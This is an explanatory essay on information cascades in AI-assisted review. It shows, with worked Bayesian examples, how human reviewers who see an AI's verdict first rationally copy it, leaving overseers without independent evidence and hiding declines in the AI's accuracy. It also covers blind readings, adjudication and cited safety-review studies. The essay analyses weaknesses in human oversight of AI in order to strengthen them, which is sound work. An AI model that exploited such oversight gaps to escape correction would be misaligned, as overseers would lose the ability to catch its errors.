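# When human reviewers see an AI's verdict first: information cascades and the value of a second opinion

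## What does it mean for a second opinion to carry information?

In AI-assisted review, an AI system judges a case and a person then gives a second opinion. Physicians make diagnoses with a program's prediction beside the scan, and social media users judge news stories that carry an AI credibility label. Companies also use one AI system to check another's output and ask staff to confirm the result. Suppose a checking system marks a chatbot's answer about household chemicals "safe". A reviewer sees the mark, reads the answer and also clicks "safe". An auditor who later finds both marks has to decide how much the second adds to the first. That depends on how the reviewer reached the verdict, which the file does not record.

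Economists have studied a closely related problem, called an "information cascade", since 1992. In a cascade, a person's best choice is the same regardless of their own observation, so nobody can infer that observation from the choice.

A few terms keep the pieces apart. The verdict is the AI system's stated judgement. The private reading is what the reviewer's own look at the case suggests, before any influence from the verdict. The report is what the reviewer records. The overseer is whoever uses verdict and report afterwards, whether an adjudicator, an auditor, a later reviewer or a training process. Report and private reading can come apart without any dishonesty: a reviewer who found the answer slightly worrying, but who knows that the checking system is usually right, may quite sensibly record "safe". (A verdict already on the screen may also shift the reading itself, which psychologists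 call anchoring. Cascade theory leaves that possibility out.)

### Adding up evidence

Suppose a checking system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer is right 70% of the time, and each is as accurate on safe answers as on unsafe ones. Suppose also that half of all answers are safe. The prior odds, meaning the odds that an answer is safe before anyone looks at it, are then 1 to 1. If 80% of answers were safe, the prior odds would be 4 to 1.

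Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest to apply using odds. The checking system marks 90 of every 100 safe answers "safe", and 10 of every 100 unsafe ones. A "safe" verdict is nine times as likely on a safe answer as on an unsafe one, so it multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by 9. A private reading of "safe" multiplies them by 70/30, or about 2.3. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the log-odds scale, on which an even chance is zero. The verdict counts for ln 9 = 2.20 and the private reading for ln 2.33 = 0.85, positive for "safe" and negative for "unsafe". *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to model people who judge news stories with the same AI label. The model adds together the weight of the label, the weight of the person's own impression and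 whatever earlier users' judgements reveal.

If the verdict is "safe" and the private reading is "unsafe", the sum is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35. That means odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a 79% chance that the answer is safe. If both are "safe", the odds are 21 to 1 and the chance is 95%.

This addition is legitimate only under conditional independence, which means that once the truth about a case is given, the verdict does not help to predict the private reading. In the example, the reviewer must correctly read 70% of the cases the AI got right and 70% of those it got wrong. Real pairs may well fail this condition, because a person and a program can rely on the same cues. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the human and the AI as drawing on a common pool of sources, and defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant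 given what the human already knows. It gives the example of a physician who counts the key test results twice because they do not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes those results into account.

When a reviewer's errors overlap with the AI's, the second opinion can tell the overseer nothing about whether the AI is right, even if the reviewer looks carefully and reports honestly. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer judges 675 of those correctly but only 25 of the 100 that the AI got wrong. The reviewer is still 70% accurate, but disagrees with the AI on a quarter of cases whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI's verdict is therefore right 90% of the time after a disagreement, the same as before the review.

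### A definition

A reviewer's report is informative if it changes the probability an overseer should assign to "safe" after seeing the AI's verdict. After a "safe" verdict alone, that probability is 90%. An honest report of an independent reading raises it to 95% if the reviewer agrees and lowers it to 79% if the reviewer disagrees. The probability stays at 90% if the report repeats the verdict regardless of what the reviewer found, or if it comes from the reviewer who shares the AI's blind spots.

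In information theory, the conditional mutual information I(report; truth | verdict) measures how much the report reduces the overseer's uncertainty about the truth, on average, when the overseer already knows the verdict. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. In the running example, the overseer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the case. The verdict leaves 0.469 bits, and an honest, independent report brings this down to 0.425, so the report adds 0.044 bits. Without the verdict, the same report would have removed 0.119 bits, so even a good second opinion adds less when the overseer already has a strong first one.

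Amin and colleagues arrive at the same quantity from decision theory. They define the marginal value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss that an ideal decision-maker could get by adding it to the information already available. With log loss, a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth. They also prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its value on its own can be any number from zero up. The ratio can exceed one when, for example, a disease is so rare that neither the physician's evidence nor the AI's would justify treatment alone, but the two together would.

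The reviewer's accuracy, whether taken alone or compared with the AI's, does not determine whether the report is informative. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding against a standard risk score for the same patients. The score was arguably more accurate, yet the physicians' decisions still helped predict which patients had needed hospital care, even given the inputs to the score. The paper's null hypothesis was that the expert's decision and the outcome are independent given those inputs. If we replace the inputs with an AI verdict, this hypothesis becomes I(report; truth | verdict) = 0.

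Information can also be measured by its value for a particular decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff would rise if a new signal were added to the decisions already available. The new signal can be human decisions, added to AI predictions. This measure and the definition by probabilities can give different results. In the running example, an overseer who only has to call each answer "safe" or "unsafe", and who considers both mistakes equally bad, gains nothing from the reviewer, because "safe" is the best call whether the answer is 95% or 79% likely to be safe after the review. An overseer who holds back any answer with more than a 15% chance of being unsafe gains a good deal, because the reviewer's dissent raises that chance from 10% to 21%.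 The definition by probabilities is more useful for oversight, since it does not require everyone who consults the file to face the same decision.

### The classic cascade

Two 1992 papers independently showed how rational people's choices can stop being informative. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) has the simpler model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person gets a private signal of the same accuracy, say 70%, and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals.

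Ann has nothing to go on but her signal, so she follows it. Suppose she adopts. Everyone now knows that her signal was favourable.

Bob comes next. If his signal is favourable too, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both adopted. Ann's adoption adds 0.85 to the log-odds in favour. Bob's adds only 0.27, because he might have had an unfavourable signal and tossed a coin. The total is 1.12, so even if Carol's own signal is unfavourable and subtracts 0.85, the probability in favour of adoption is still about 57%. She therefore adopts whatever her signal, which means she is in a cascade. The next person can work this out, learns nothing from Carol's choice, and adopts for the same reason. Even after a thousand adoptions, the evidence in favour is still the 1.12 from the first two.

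The group does badly even though nobody in this example makes a mistake. When each private signal is right 70% of the time, the first two people start a cascade in 79% of runs, and in 19.5% of all runs that cascade is on the wrong option. If the first two choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first. In the long run, the crowd settles on the right option about 75% of the time, barely more often than one person alone would choose it. If the signals themselves were public, later people would become almost certain which option is right.

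*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with an example in which a hundred diners choose in turn between two restaurants. The prior odds favour restaurant A by 51 to 49, or 0.04 in log-odds. Ninety-nine diners have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she follows the prior and goes to A. She would have gone there with either signal, so her choice, in Banerjee's words, "provides no new information" to the third diner, and all hundred end up at A. Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options and some people with no signal, but there too, once the first two people have picked the same option for a reason, the third normally ignores her own signal and follows them.

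### What the result depends on

Several assumptions do the work, and each has a counterpart in review.

People see each other's choices but not the signals behind them. If Bob had shown Carol his signal as well as his decision, the shared evidence would have kept growing, and a long enough run of contrary signals would have reversed the crowd's choice. An overseer who receives only a reviewer's decision has the same problem as Carol. The reviewer can avoid this by also reporting their observations, provided they made them honestly and without regard to the AI's verdict.

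Adopting is the best choice whether a person is 57% or 99% confident that it is right, so the choice doesn't show how confident they are. Banerjee contrasts this with a setting in which each person announces their best numerical estimate of an unknown quantity. Each person's signal then shifts their estimate a little, later people can infer the signal from the estimate, and the estimates converge on the truth. A reviewer who agreed with the AI's verdict but reported "79% safe" instead of "safe" would reveal that their private reading dissented.

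Each person wants only to be right, so Carol gains nothing by informing those behind her. Banerjee calls the resulting harm to them an externality, because it falls on people other than the one making the choice. He distinguishes his explanation from theories in which people imitate others to look competent to an employer. A cascade can form without laziness, conformism or fear for one's career. By this logic, a reviewer whose pay depends on individual accuracy has no reason to record a weak contrary reading.

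Signals are also limited in strength. A 70% signal never counts for more than 0.85 in log-odds, so a finite amount of public evidence can always outweigh it. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) instead models agents who observe the truth through bell-shaped noise, and applies the model to teams of humans and AI systems. Occasionally an observation is strong enough to override any earlier decision, so a complete cascade never forms. Reviewers probably fall between these two models. Most cases leave them with a mild impression, but a reviewer who spots a plainly dangerous instruction in an answer marked "safe" has a signal much stronger than 70%.

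### From a queue of people to an AI system and one reviewer

In AI-assisted review, unlike in the classic model, the first mover is a machine and may be much more accurate than the person who follows. Ann and Bob together gave Carol 1.12 units of evidence, whereas the verdict in the running example provides 2.20 by itself. In their discussion of "fashion leaders", Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found that others immediately copy a first mover who is even slightly more accurate. A large advantage in accuracy also makes the cascade harder to break. In the classic model, one contrary public signal, even one slightly weaker than a private signal, can be enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. In the running example, a contrary public signal as strong as one private reading reduces the verdict's 2.20 to 1.35, which still outweighs the reviewer's 0.85.

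AI review also differs from the restaurant story in that often only one person comes after the AI. In the restaurant story, later diners bear the loss, though in a long queue someone with better information may eventually arrive and break the cascade. With a single reviewer, nobody comes later to be misled or to correct the error. The loss falls on the overseer, who already had the AI's verdict and asked for the reviewer's report to learn something more.

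## When should a rational reviewer repeat the AI's verdict?

A reviewer has a decision to make only when their private reading of an answer conflicts with the AI's verdict. This happens when the AI has marked the answer "safe" and the reviewer thinks it is unsafe, or the other way round. Suppose for now that the reviewer wants only to record the correct label, must choose either "safe" or "unsafe", and knows that half of all answers are safe.

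### The copying condition

Write a for the AI's accuracy and q for the reviewer's. If their errors are independent, a conflict in which the AI is right has probability a(1 − q), and a conflict in which the reviewer is right has probability (1 − a)q. The reviewer should side with the AI when

a(1 − q) > (1 − a)q.

Multiplying out gives a − aq > q − aq, which simplifies to a > q. A reviewer who knows that the AI is more accurate should therefore side with it whenever the two disagree, and so record the AI's verdict in every case. Lu and colleagues call the comparison of a with q the "Gateway". *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which treats advice-taking as a signal-detection problem, likewise finds that leaning towards the AI helps when the AI is more accurate.

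In the running example, the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer misreads 270 of those. The AI gets the other 100 wrong, and the reviewer reads 70 of those correctly. They therefore disagree in 340 cases, and the AI is right in 270 of them, or 79.4%. A reviewer who always trusted their own reading would fix 70 errors but introduce 270 new ones, and their accuracy would be 70% instead of 90%. It would be best to dissent in only the 70 cases where the AI is wrong, but the reviewer can't identify them from a yes-or-no reading, so a rational reviewer repeats the AI's verdict in all 340.

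Any lead in accuracy, however small, is enough reason for the reviewer to repeat the AI's verdict. If the AI were right 71% of the time, it would be right in only 51% of disagreements, but the reviewer should still repeat its verdict every time. If it were right 69% of the time, the reviewer should always follow their own reading. A two-point improvement in the AI therefore means that the reviewer's reports go from revealing every private reading to revealing none.

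The condition also holds when the AI's and the reviewer's errors are not independent. The AI's accuracy, a, is the share of cases where both are right plus the share where only the AI is right. The reviewer's accuracy, q, is the share where both are right plus the share where only the reviewer is right. The share where both are right cancels in a − q, leaving the share where only the AI is right minus the share where only the reviewer is right. With independent errors, that difference is 270 − 70 = 200 cases in 1,000. For the reviewer described earlier who shares the AI's blind spots, it is 225 − 25 = 200. Correlation changes the number of conflicts and how often the AI is right in them, but not whether the reviewer should defer.

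Seeing the AI's verdict improves the reviewer's own accuracy, here cutting their error rate from 30% to 10%. Amin and colleagues prove that access to an AI's signal cannot make a person worse off if that person combines it correctly with what they know.

Reviewers act on what they believe about the AI's accuracy and their own. Someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time will copy it even if the true figure is 60%, and will then do worse than they would have done alone. Lu and colleagues simulated sequences of 50 users, each with 70% accurate impressions, who saw a label that was right only 55% of the time. The crowd settled on the right answer about 77% of the time when users believed the label was less accurate than their own impressions, but only about 55% of the time when they believed it was more accurate.

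Overconfidence in one's own judgment has the opposite effect. A reviewer who wrongly believes they are 95% accurate will record their private reading every time. Their reports will be wrong three times as often as the AI's verdicts, but each one will give the overseer new information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, makes a similar point about people who decide one after another. Someone who slightly overrates their own signal uses it where a better-calibrated person would toss a coin, which improves the decisions of everyone after them.

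### Ties, and why one verdict is enough

If the AI and the reviewer are each right 70% of the time, then out of 1,000 cases there are 210 conflicts in which the AI is right and 210 in which the reviewer is. Both verdicts are equally likely to be correct when they conflict, so the theory needs a tie-breaking rule. Lu and colleagues assume that the reviewer defers to the AI, in which case the report reveals nothing about the reviewer's own reading. If the reviewer sticks with their own reading, the report shows what it was.

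A reviewer who tosses a coin when their own reading contradicts the verdict, as Bob did, agrees with 85% of correct verdicts (the 70% they read correctly, plus half of the other 30%) and 65% of wrong ones. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by 85/65, or 1.31, which is the 0.27 in log-odds that Carol gained when Bob adopted the verdict. If the reviewer disagrees, their own reading must have contradicted the verdict.

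Exact ties should be rare in practice. They matter in the classic model only because it assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which is also why its cascades take two people to start. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues described a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. This should make the referee more likely to reject it too, and a second rejection should make the next referee even more likely to do so.

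A verdict that is right 90% of the time outweighs one reviewer's contrary reading on its own, because it is worth about 2.6 private readings (log-odds of 2.20 divided by 0.85). If two reviewers independently read an answer marked "safe" as unsafe, there would still be a 62% chance that it is safe. A third contrary reading would lower that to 41% and reverse the decision. But if the three reviewers work one after another and each sees the verdict first, the first rationally records "safe". The second learns nothing from that and also records "safe", as does the third. The file then shows four marks of "safe", including the AI's, on an answer that is probably unsafe given the combined evidence.

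### Reporting a probability

A reviewer who enters "79% safe" instead of pressing "safe" reveals that their own reading disagreed with the AI's verdict, since an agreeing reading would have produced 95%. The overseer can recover that reading by subtracting the verdict's log-odds (2.20) from the report's (1.35), which leaves −0.85.

The reviewer needs a reason to be precise, which a suitable scoring rule can provide. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. A reviewer in a conflict expects a penalty of 0.163 for entering 79.4% and 0.206 for entering 100%, so they do better by reporting their true estimate, even without being asked to think about the overseer.

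To work backwards, the overseer also needs to know how much the reviewer trusts the AI. A reviewer who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and whose own reading agrees with its "safe" verdict, should enter 90%. A reviewer who thinks it is right 95% of the time, but who reads the same answer as unsafe, should enter 89%. These entries look almost the same on the form, so an overseer who has many reviewers and no record of how much each trusts the AI could easily mistake disagreement with the AI for agreement.

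A coarse scale can undo the benefit. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues works through an example with the same squared penalty. A person with a 70% accurate signal and nothing else to go on must choose between 0 and 1. They follow their signal and expect a penalty of 0.30. If they can also choose one half, that option carries a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth is. They therefore choose it whatever their signal, and later people learn nothing from their choice. Adding an "unsure" button can hide reviewers' signals in the same way, even though it gives them more options.

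In the running example, three evenly spaced options (0%, 50% and 100%) don't help either, because 79% and 95% both round to 100%. Four options are enough, because 79% then rounds to 67% while 95% still rounds to 100%. Weak readings need a much finer scale. The survey found that when readings are right only 51% of the time, going from 3 options to 49 gains nothing, since a single reading moves the estimate by less than half a step.

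### When one mistake costs more than the other

Letting a dangerous answer through (a miss) is usually worse than holding back a harmless one (a false alarm). When the AI's verdict is "safe" but the reviewer's private reading is "unsafe", the chance that the answer is unsafe is 20.6%. Recording "unsafe" is the better choice if 0.206 times the harm of a miss exceeds 0.794 times the harm of a false alarm, which means a miss must be more than 3.86 times as harmful.

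Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the AI has marked 500 answers "safe". On average, 450 are safe and 50 are not. A reviewer who copies the verdict misses all 50, which is as bad as 500 false alarms. A reviewer who goes by their own reading catches 35 of the 50 but wrongly flags 135 safe answers. The 15 misses and 135 false alarms are together as bad as 285 false alarms, so a rational reviewer's report now depends on their own reading.

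The reviewer's report is also uninformative if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Even when the AI's verdict and the reviewer's own reading are both "safe", the answer has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, so at that point the reviewer should flag every answer.

If misses are worse than false alarms, a reviewer has more reason to repeat an "unsafe" verdict. A reviewer who reads the answer as safe still puts the chance that it is unsafe at 79%, and would clear it only if a miss were less than about a quarter as bad as a false alarm. So when misses are the worse mistake, the reviewer's recorded verdict can reflect their own evidence after a "safe" verdict from the AI, but not after an "unsafe" one. That is probably better than the reverse if the overseer mainly worries about hazards that the AI has let through.

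Reviewers can also have a personal stake in whether they follow the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who adopts an AI's recommendation when their confidence in their own initial choice is below a cutoff. A penalty for relying on AI lowers the cutoff, so at some confidence levels the worker keeps their own choice even though switching would make them more accurate. A reward for relying on AI raises the cutoff, so some workers switch when they should have kept their own choice.

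In the running example, a reviewer whose own judgment conflicts with the AI's verdict has a 79.4% chance of being right if they side with the AI and a 20.6% chance if they dissent. A fine for each concurrence would therefore have to exceed 59% of the value of a correct answer to make the reviewer dissent. If it exceeded 91%, the reviewer would start contradicting even verdicts they agree with.

### Rare hazards

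Most monitoring systems look for rare events. Suppose only 1% of answers are unsafe, and the AI and the reviewer are as accurate as before on both safe and unsafe answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are unsafe, and the AI marks 90 of them "unsafe", along with 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The reviewer judges 63 of those 90 to be unsafe, and 297 of the 990. So both consider 360 answers unsafe, but only 63 of them (17.5%) actually are.

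A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore record "safe" even when the AI's verdict and their own reading are both "unsafe". A reviewer who always records "safe" is wrong in 1% of cases, while the AI is wrong in 10%. This is a cascade in which the report depends only on the base rate, and not on the AI's verdict or the reviewer's own reading.

A more accurate AI can make the reviewer's own evidence matter where it otherwise would not. Lu and colleagues show that the AI needs less accuracy to override the reviewer's reading when the prior odds favour its verdict, and more when they oppose it. At a 1% base rate, the reviewer should repeat an "unsafe" verdict whatever their own reading only if the AI is at least 99.6% accurate. If the AI is less than 97.7% accurate, the reviewer should dismiss every alarm. Between those thresholds, the alarm and the base rate are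 close enough to balance that the reviewer's own reading decides. With a 98% accurate AI, an alarm that the reviewer agrees with has a 54% chance of being real.

Few safety teams would want their reviewers to minimise the number of errors, because when hazards are rare, that amounts to ignoring them. Reviewers need to weigh the harm of each type of error along with the base rate. For a given base rate and AI verdict, they should follow their own private reading only when the harm of a missed hazard, relative to that of a false alarm, falls within a certain range. Below that range they should always record "safe", and above it always "unsafe".

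| Share of answers that are unsafe | AI verdict | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, at which the report follows the private reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | "safe" | 3.86 to 21 |
| 50% | "unsafe" | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| 1% | "safe" | 382 to 2,079 |
| 1% | "unsafe" | 4.7 to 25.7 |

If 1% of answers are hazardous and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer is useful on the AI's 1,080 alarms, confirming 360 and clearing the rest. The reviewer adds nothing on the 8,920 answers marked "safe", which include all 10 hazards that the AI missed. The reviewer should act on a suspicion about one of these answers only if a miss is more than 382 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true for a recipe that could kill someone.

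The ranges for the two verdicts do not overlap at either base rate. In general, they could overlap only if the reviewer were at least as accurate as the AI. Changing the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" divides the odds that the answer is safe by 9 × 9 = 81. Changing the private reading in the same way divides them by only 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4, which is why the top of each range is about 5.4 times the bottom. So when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, and the verdict and private reading are both yes or no, any given combination of costs and base rate can make the reviewer's yes-or-no report informative after at most one of the two verdicts.

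### Evidence of varying strength

So far, every verdict has carried the same weight, and so has every reading. But many AI systems produce a score, and Lu and colleagues extend their model to include scores. If the score is a trustworthy probability and the prior odds are even, the copying condition applies to each case separately. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time should copy the AI when its score for "safe" is above 70% or below 30%, and follow their own reading in between. If the score is 60% and the reviewer reads the answer as unsafe, the combined probability that it is safe is 39%, so they should record "unsafe". A system that is right 90% of the time may still give scores between 30% and 70% on its hardest cases. If the screen shows only "safe", the reviewer cannot tell these hard cases from the easy ones.

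The strength of the reviewer's evidence also varies. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call private beliefs bounded if their strength has a limit, as it does for a 70% reading, and unbounded if signals of any strength can occur, however rarely. A long queue of people eventually settles on the right choice if their beliefs are unbounded, but it can settle on the wrong one if their beliefs are bounded.

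Ohio State University's lecture notes on *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* give one example with bounded private signals and one with unbounded signals. In the bounded example, a private signal can move a person from an even chance to anywhere between 40% and 67%. Such a reviewer would have no reason to overrule a "safe" verdict that is right 90% of the time, because even the strongest possible reading of "unsafe" leaves an 82% chance that the answer is safe. In the unbounded example, signals can produce any belief between 0 and 1, so a rational reviewer would overrule the same "safe" verdict whenever the private reading alone puts the chance of "safe" below 10%.

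To see how much difference this makes with the accuracies used so far, suppose the reviewer's impression of how dangerous an answer is can be expressed as a number. Impressions follow a bell curve centered on 0 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones. A reviewer who has not seen the verdict calls an answer unsafe if the number is above 0.5. That rule is right 70% of the time if 0.5 equals 0.524 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.9535.

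Seo and colleagues give the formula for the cutoff in this kind of model. It is 0.5 plus the squared standard deviation times the log-odds that the answer is safe, given everything except the impression. After a "safe" verdict those log-odds are 2.197, so the cutoff is

0.5 + 0.909 × 2.197 = 2.50.

The weight of evidence in an impression is its distance from 0.5, divided by 0.909. As a check, an impression of 2.50 has a weight of 2.20, which equals the weight of the verdict.

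After a "safe" verdict, an unsafe answer has to look at least 1.57 standard deviations worse than the average unsafe answer to reach this cutoff, and 5.8% do. A safe answer has to look 2.62 standard deviations worse than the average safe answer, and 0.44% do. By symmetry, the figures after an "unsafe" verdict are the same, with safe and unsafe answers swapped.

Out of 10,000 cases, the AI gets 1,000 wrong. The reviewer corrects 58 of these errors but wrongly overturns about 40 of the 9,000 correct verdicts. The reviewer's accuracy is 90.2%, against 90% for the AI alone, and they repeat the AI's verdict in 99% of cases. Without seeing the AI's verdicts, the same reviewer would have disagreed with 700 of the 1,000 errors, but also with 2,700 of the correct verdicts.

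This is not strictly a cascade, but in practice it is close to one, and it gets closer quickly as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the reviewer would correct only 1.1% of its errors. With the original AI, a more accurate reviewer who is right 75% of the time would correct 17% of errors, and one who is right 80% of the time would correct 32%. The exact shape of the bell curve seems to matter less. The unbounded example in the Ohio State notes has a quite different distribution, and there a reviewer who is right 75% of the time would correct 19% of errors.

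Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in their 2021 survey that the choice between bounded and unbounded signals is largely a matter of convenience, since no data could distinguish signals that are extremely strong and extremely rare from signals that never occur. That seems right for review too, because a single reviewer never reaches the long run in which the distinction decides the outcome. The more important question is how often a case gives the reviewer evidence stronger than nine to one against the AI. This must depend heavily on the work. A reviewer who knows that two named chemicals produce a toxic gas has such evidence at once, while one who judges whether a tone is manipulative may never have it.

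When deliberate reversals are this rare, accidental ones can outnumber them. The Ohio State notes list accident as one reason someone might break with a herd. In the bell-curve example, the AI is wrong in 59% of the cases where the reviewer reverses its verdict. If the reviewer also hits the wrong button in one case out of a hundred, that figure drops to 34%.

Costs have a more gradual effect here than they did with yes-or-no readings. In the formula by Seo and colleagues, they shift the same cutoff that the verdict shifts. If a miss costs 3.86 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff after a "safe" verdict falls from 2.50 to 1.27, and the reviewer catches 39% of the hazards that the AI missed while flagging 9% of the answers that the AI rightly passed. If a miss costs nine times as much, the two shifts cancel and the cutoff returns to 0.5, so the reviewer's best report after a "safe" verdict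 is the one they would have made without seeing it. After an "unsafe" verdict at the same ratio, the two shifts add up, and the reviewer corrects only about one in 8,000 of the AI's false alarms.

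## What is lost when the reviewer's own reading drops out?

A reviewer who makes the final yes-or-no decision and is less accurate than the AI loses no accuracy by copying its verdict. In the running example, no rule for combining the two answers beats the AI's own 90% accuracy. Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds and a penalty for the mistakes people make in using it. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person it assists. An organisation could reasonably conclude that it should stop paying for the review.

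In an information cascade, following the AI's verdict is correct as far as the reviewer's own decision goes. But the overseer loses the second source of evidence that the reviewer was meant to provide, because the reviewer's verdict only repeats the AI's.

### Sending disagreements to an adjudicator

Suppose the reviewer gives a blind reading of each case, meaning a report made without any sight of the verdict. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, 1,000 cases divide up like this:

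| | AI right | AI wrong | Share where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Reviewer disagrees | 270 | 70 | 20.6% |

The reviewer and the AI disagree in 34% of cases, and the AI is wrong more than four times as often in those cases as in the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, an overseer can send the 340 disputed ones to a perfect adjudicator, say a chemist with time to check each answer. The chemist finds all 70 errors among them, and the error rate drops from 10% to 3%. After a cascade, there are no disputes to send. The overseer could still send the chemist 340 cases at random, but those would contain only 34 errors on average.

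Real adjudicators make mistakes too. If an adjudicator has the final say and is right in a share r of the disputed cases, they fix 70r errors and introduce 270(1 − r) new ones. This lowers the error rate only if r is above 79.4%. With 90% accuracy, the error rate falls to 6.4%. A second reviewer with the usual 70% accuracy would raise it to 13.2%, so the arrangement in *Beyond AI advice*, where a second human breaks the tie, would make results worse with these numbers.

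A disagreement rate of 34% is plausible. On chest X-rays, *CheXthought* (2026) reports 32.3% overall disagreement between three AI models and human readers, almost the same as the disagreement among the humans (31.8%).

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI answers on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Three people rated each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The humans were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the humans were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would reach 78.0% accuracy. That is a large gain, but it would probably be smaller in everyday work, because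 the team deliberately chose tasks on which models do badly.

These raters' correction rate, the share of the AI's errors on which the human report is right, was 36.7%. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, it would have been 62.5%, the same as their overall accuracy. If the reviewer in the running example corrected 37 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 70, while staying 70% accurate overall, there would be 274 disputes, and the AI would be wrong in 13.5% of them. A perfect adjudicator would then bring the error rate down to 6.3%, so the 3% above is optimistic.

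Shi and colleagues also tried replacing the adjudicator with software that chose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best-performing rule in each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever source was better overall for every case. Blind readings can show the overseer which cases to look into, but a person still has to review them.

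The list was worse when the AI helped the raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order. Their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), but their correction rate fell to 20.6%, which lowers the calculated maximum accuracy of a perfect adjudicator from 78.0% to 72.4%. In another condition, the AI model Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in most of the answers for the rater to check. Human accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On unsafe plans, accuracy dropped from 89.7% without help to 81.2% and 84.9% in the two assisted conditions. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. An organisation that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have seen little change or even an improvement.

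Disagreement is a much poorer filter when hazards are rare. In the earlier example where 1% of answers are unsafe, 10 of the 8,920 answers that the AI passes are hazardous. A blind reviewer objects to 7 of the 10, but also to 2,673 of the safe answers. The adjudicator has to check 383 objections for every hazard found. Checking answers at random would take 892 checks per hazard, so the reviewer helps, but few organisations could manage either workload.

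### What a reading is worth depends on what the overseer can do

An overseer who can only label answers, and who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, gains nothing from the reviewer's reading. The reading can help if the overseer also has the option of sending cases to an adjudicator. Suppose a wrong final label is a loss of 1, and adjudication is always correct but carries a loss of c. Without the reviewer's reading, the overseer can accept the AI's verdict and lose 0.10 on average, or adjudicate and lose c. With the reading, the overseer should adjudicate cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree if c is below 0.206, and cases where they agree as well if c is below 0.045.

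The reading therefore affects what the overseer does only when c is between 0.045 and 0.206. In that range the average loss with the reading is 0.34c + 0.03. The reading reduces the loss most at c = 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.064. Regardless of the reading, the overseer should accept every verdict if the loss from an adjudication is more than about a fifth of the loss from a mistake, and adjudicate everything if it is less than about a twentieth.

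The report's information value is 0.044 bits throughout, but the two measures are connected. A report that still has information value once the verdict is known improves at least one possible decision, while a report that has none leaves every probability unchanged and so can't improve any. A cascade therefore removes the report's value for every overseer, whatever decision they face.

This matters because one file often serves several people. When reviewers copy the AI's verdict, a website that only needs a label loses nothing, but an auditor who has to choose which cases get the chemist's time loses the only human evidence they had. When nobody knows in advance what decision a signal will inform, Guo and colleagues propose checking its value under all proper scoring rules, which reward people for stating their true probabilities. Amin and colleagues show that under one such rule, the squared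 penalty, a signal's value equals the reduction in variance. Here the private reading reduces the variance from 0.090 to 0.084, a modest gain that fairly represents what one 70% accurate reading can add to a 90% accurate verdict when no adjudicator is available.

Blind readings also let the overseer monitor the AI's accuracy. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the agreement rate is 0.3 + 0.4a, where a is the AI's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, agreement is 66%. If an update reduced the AI's accuracy to 80%, agreement would fall to 62%, which an overseer could detect with several hundred readings. In a cascade, agreement stays at 100% no matter how inaccurate the AI becomes, at least until the reviewers learn of the problem from someone else.

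### Agreement that looks like evidence

An overseer who doesn't know that the reviewer copied the AI is even worse off, because they count the reviewer's verdict as independent evidence. They put the probability that an answer is safe at 0.955 when it is still 0.90. Over 1,000 cases where the AI and the reviewer agree, the overseer expects 45 errors, but there are 100.

The mistake grows with every reviewer. Lu and colleagues compare an outside observer who understands the cascade with a naive one who takes every report for a separate private reading. When all N reviewers copy the AI, the naive observer's log-odds are too high by

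N × (weight of one reading) − (weight of the verdict).

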